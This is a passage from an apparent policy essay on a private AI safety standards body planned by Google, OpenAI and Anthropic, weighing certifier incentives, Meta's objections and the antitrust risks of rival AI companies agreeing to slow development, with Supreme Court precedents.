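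Critics can object that competing certifiers have a reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did, and that a company with legal protection has less reason to prevent misuse. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete, and government could withdraw a lax certifier's licence. It might not do so in time, since officials would need to notice the problem before an accident revealed it. Still, Ball's certifiers would answer to a public authority, unlike the three companies' planned body.

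Zuckerberg publicly opposed the joint public-private regulator that the White House was considering and had questioned the need for more AI rules, but he signed the accord. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended.

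A company can have good controls without a new regulator, and Meta had a legitimate reason to be wary of standards that three of its competitors would write. But it is hard to build public confidence on audits the public cannot see. Zuckerberg's opposition also helped stop the government's version, which unintentionally left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to design the standards on their own, with no official Meta could appeal to.

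### What rivals may lawfully agree

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not dispute the need for guardrails, but said the question was who writes them and whose interests they protect.

The accusation also matters legally, because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone who loses money because of one can sue for three times the loss. Agreeing on a format for incident reports is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing to delay new models is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy. An agreement to deny computing power to uncertified developers is also much riskier, especially when a company such as Google competes with the developers who rent its computers.

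A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In the 1970s an American association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because antitrust law does not allow an industry to decide that competition itself is harmful.

Companies have also used standards bodies to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, kept plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code by packing the deciding meeting with more than 200 new members, who voted against it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct. Developers of open models could make a similar complaint if developers of closed models voted for a standard that no open model could meet.

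Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show why public backing matters. In 1963, the Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by making its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas dealer without explaining why. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975, the Court ruled that the exchange was immune from an antitrust suit by investors over the fixed commissions it set for its members. Price-fixing is normally among the clearest antitrust violations, but the SEC had the power to supervise commissions and had used it.

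So the same industry body can be liable when it acts alone and protected when a public agency supervises it. Supervision also helps companies that the body might harm, because they can ask the agency to overturn an unfair decision. The planned authority would not have this protection, and companies could not appeal its decisions to an agency. Trump's signature on the accord does not change this, since a president cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by signing a pledge with them. The Justice Department could say it did not intend to sue, but competitors and state governments still could.

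An intermediary can reduce the antitrust risk in some cases. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers need a third party, public or private, to share safety information without breaking antitrust law. The Forum already fills this role for information about jailbreaks. However, an agreement on the pace of development would bind the companies, whereas a warning leaves each one free to decide how to respond.

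Competitors are legally allowed to lobby together for a law, though, even one that would hurt their rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could jointly ask Congress for a compulsory waiting period that might be illegal if they agreed on it among themselves. This gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a strong reason to prefer regulation to a private deal.

### What the companies asked for first

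Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight of their standards body and gave up on that oversight only after the White House's draft order stalled. This is strong evidence against the claim that they devised the body to escape it. Hassabis had proposed that government eventually make testing a condition of releasing a model, which is more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires.

The July requests are harder to dismiss as empty talk than the September ones. The administration disliked regulation and might never have agreed to either, but when Hassabis published his proposal, the Treasury Secretary had been working on a similar one, so the companies had a real chance of getting what they asked for.

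After the sudden restrictions of June, however, the companies could not expect to avoid oversight, and a regulator with published rules that industry helped write was attractive even to a company that cared only about profit. OpenAI's plan would also have overridden state laws, and a federal testing requirement would have applied to Meta and other competitors that might not join voluntarily.

The companies' preference for federal oversight is therefore weak evidence about whether they wanted to shape the rules in their own favour. Government backing stops free-riders and makes cooperation lawful, so a sincere company and one hoping to burden its rivals would want it for much the same reasons. The terms they would accept are more revealing, particularly on state laws. The November revision of the FRONTIER Act would give them federal supervision but leave stronger state protections in force,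 so their response to it will be better evidence than anything they said in the summer.
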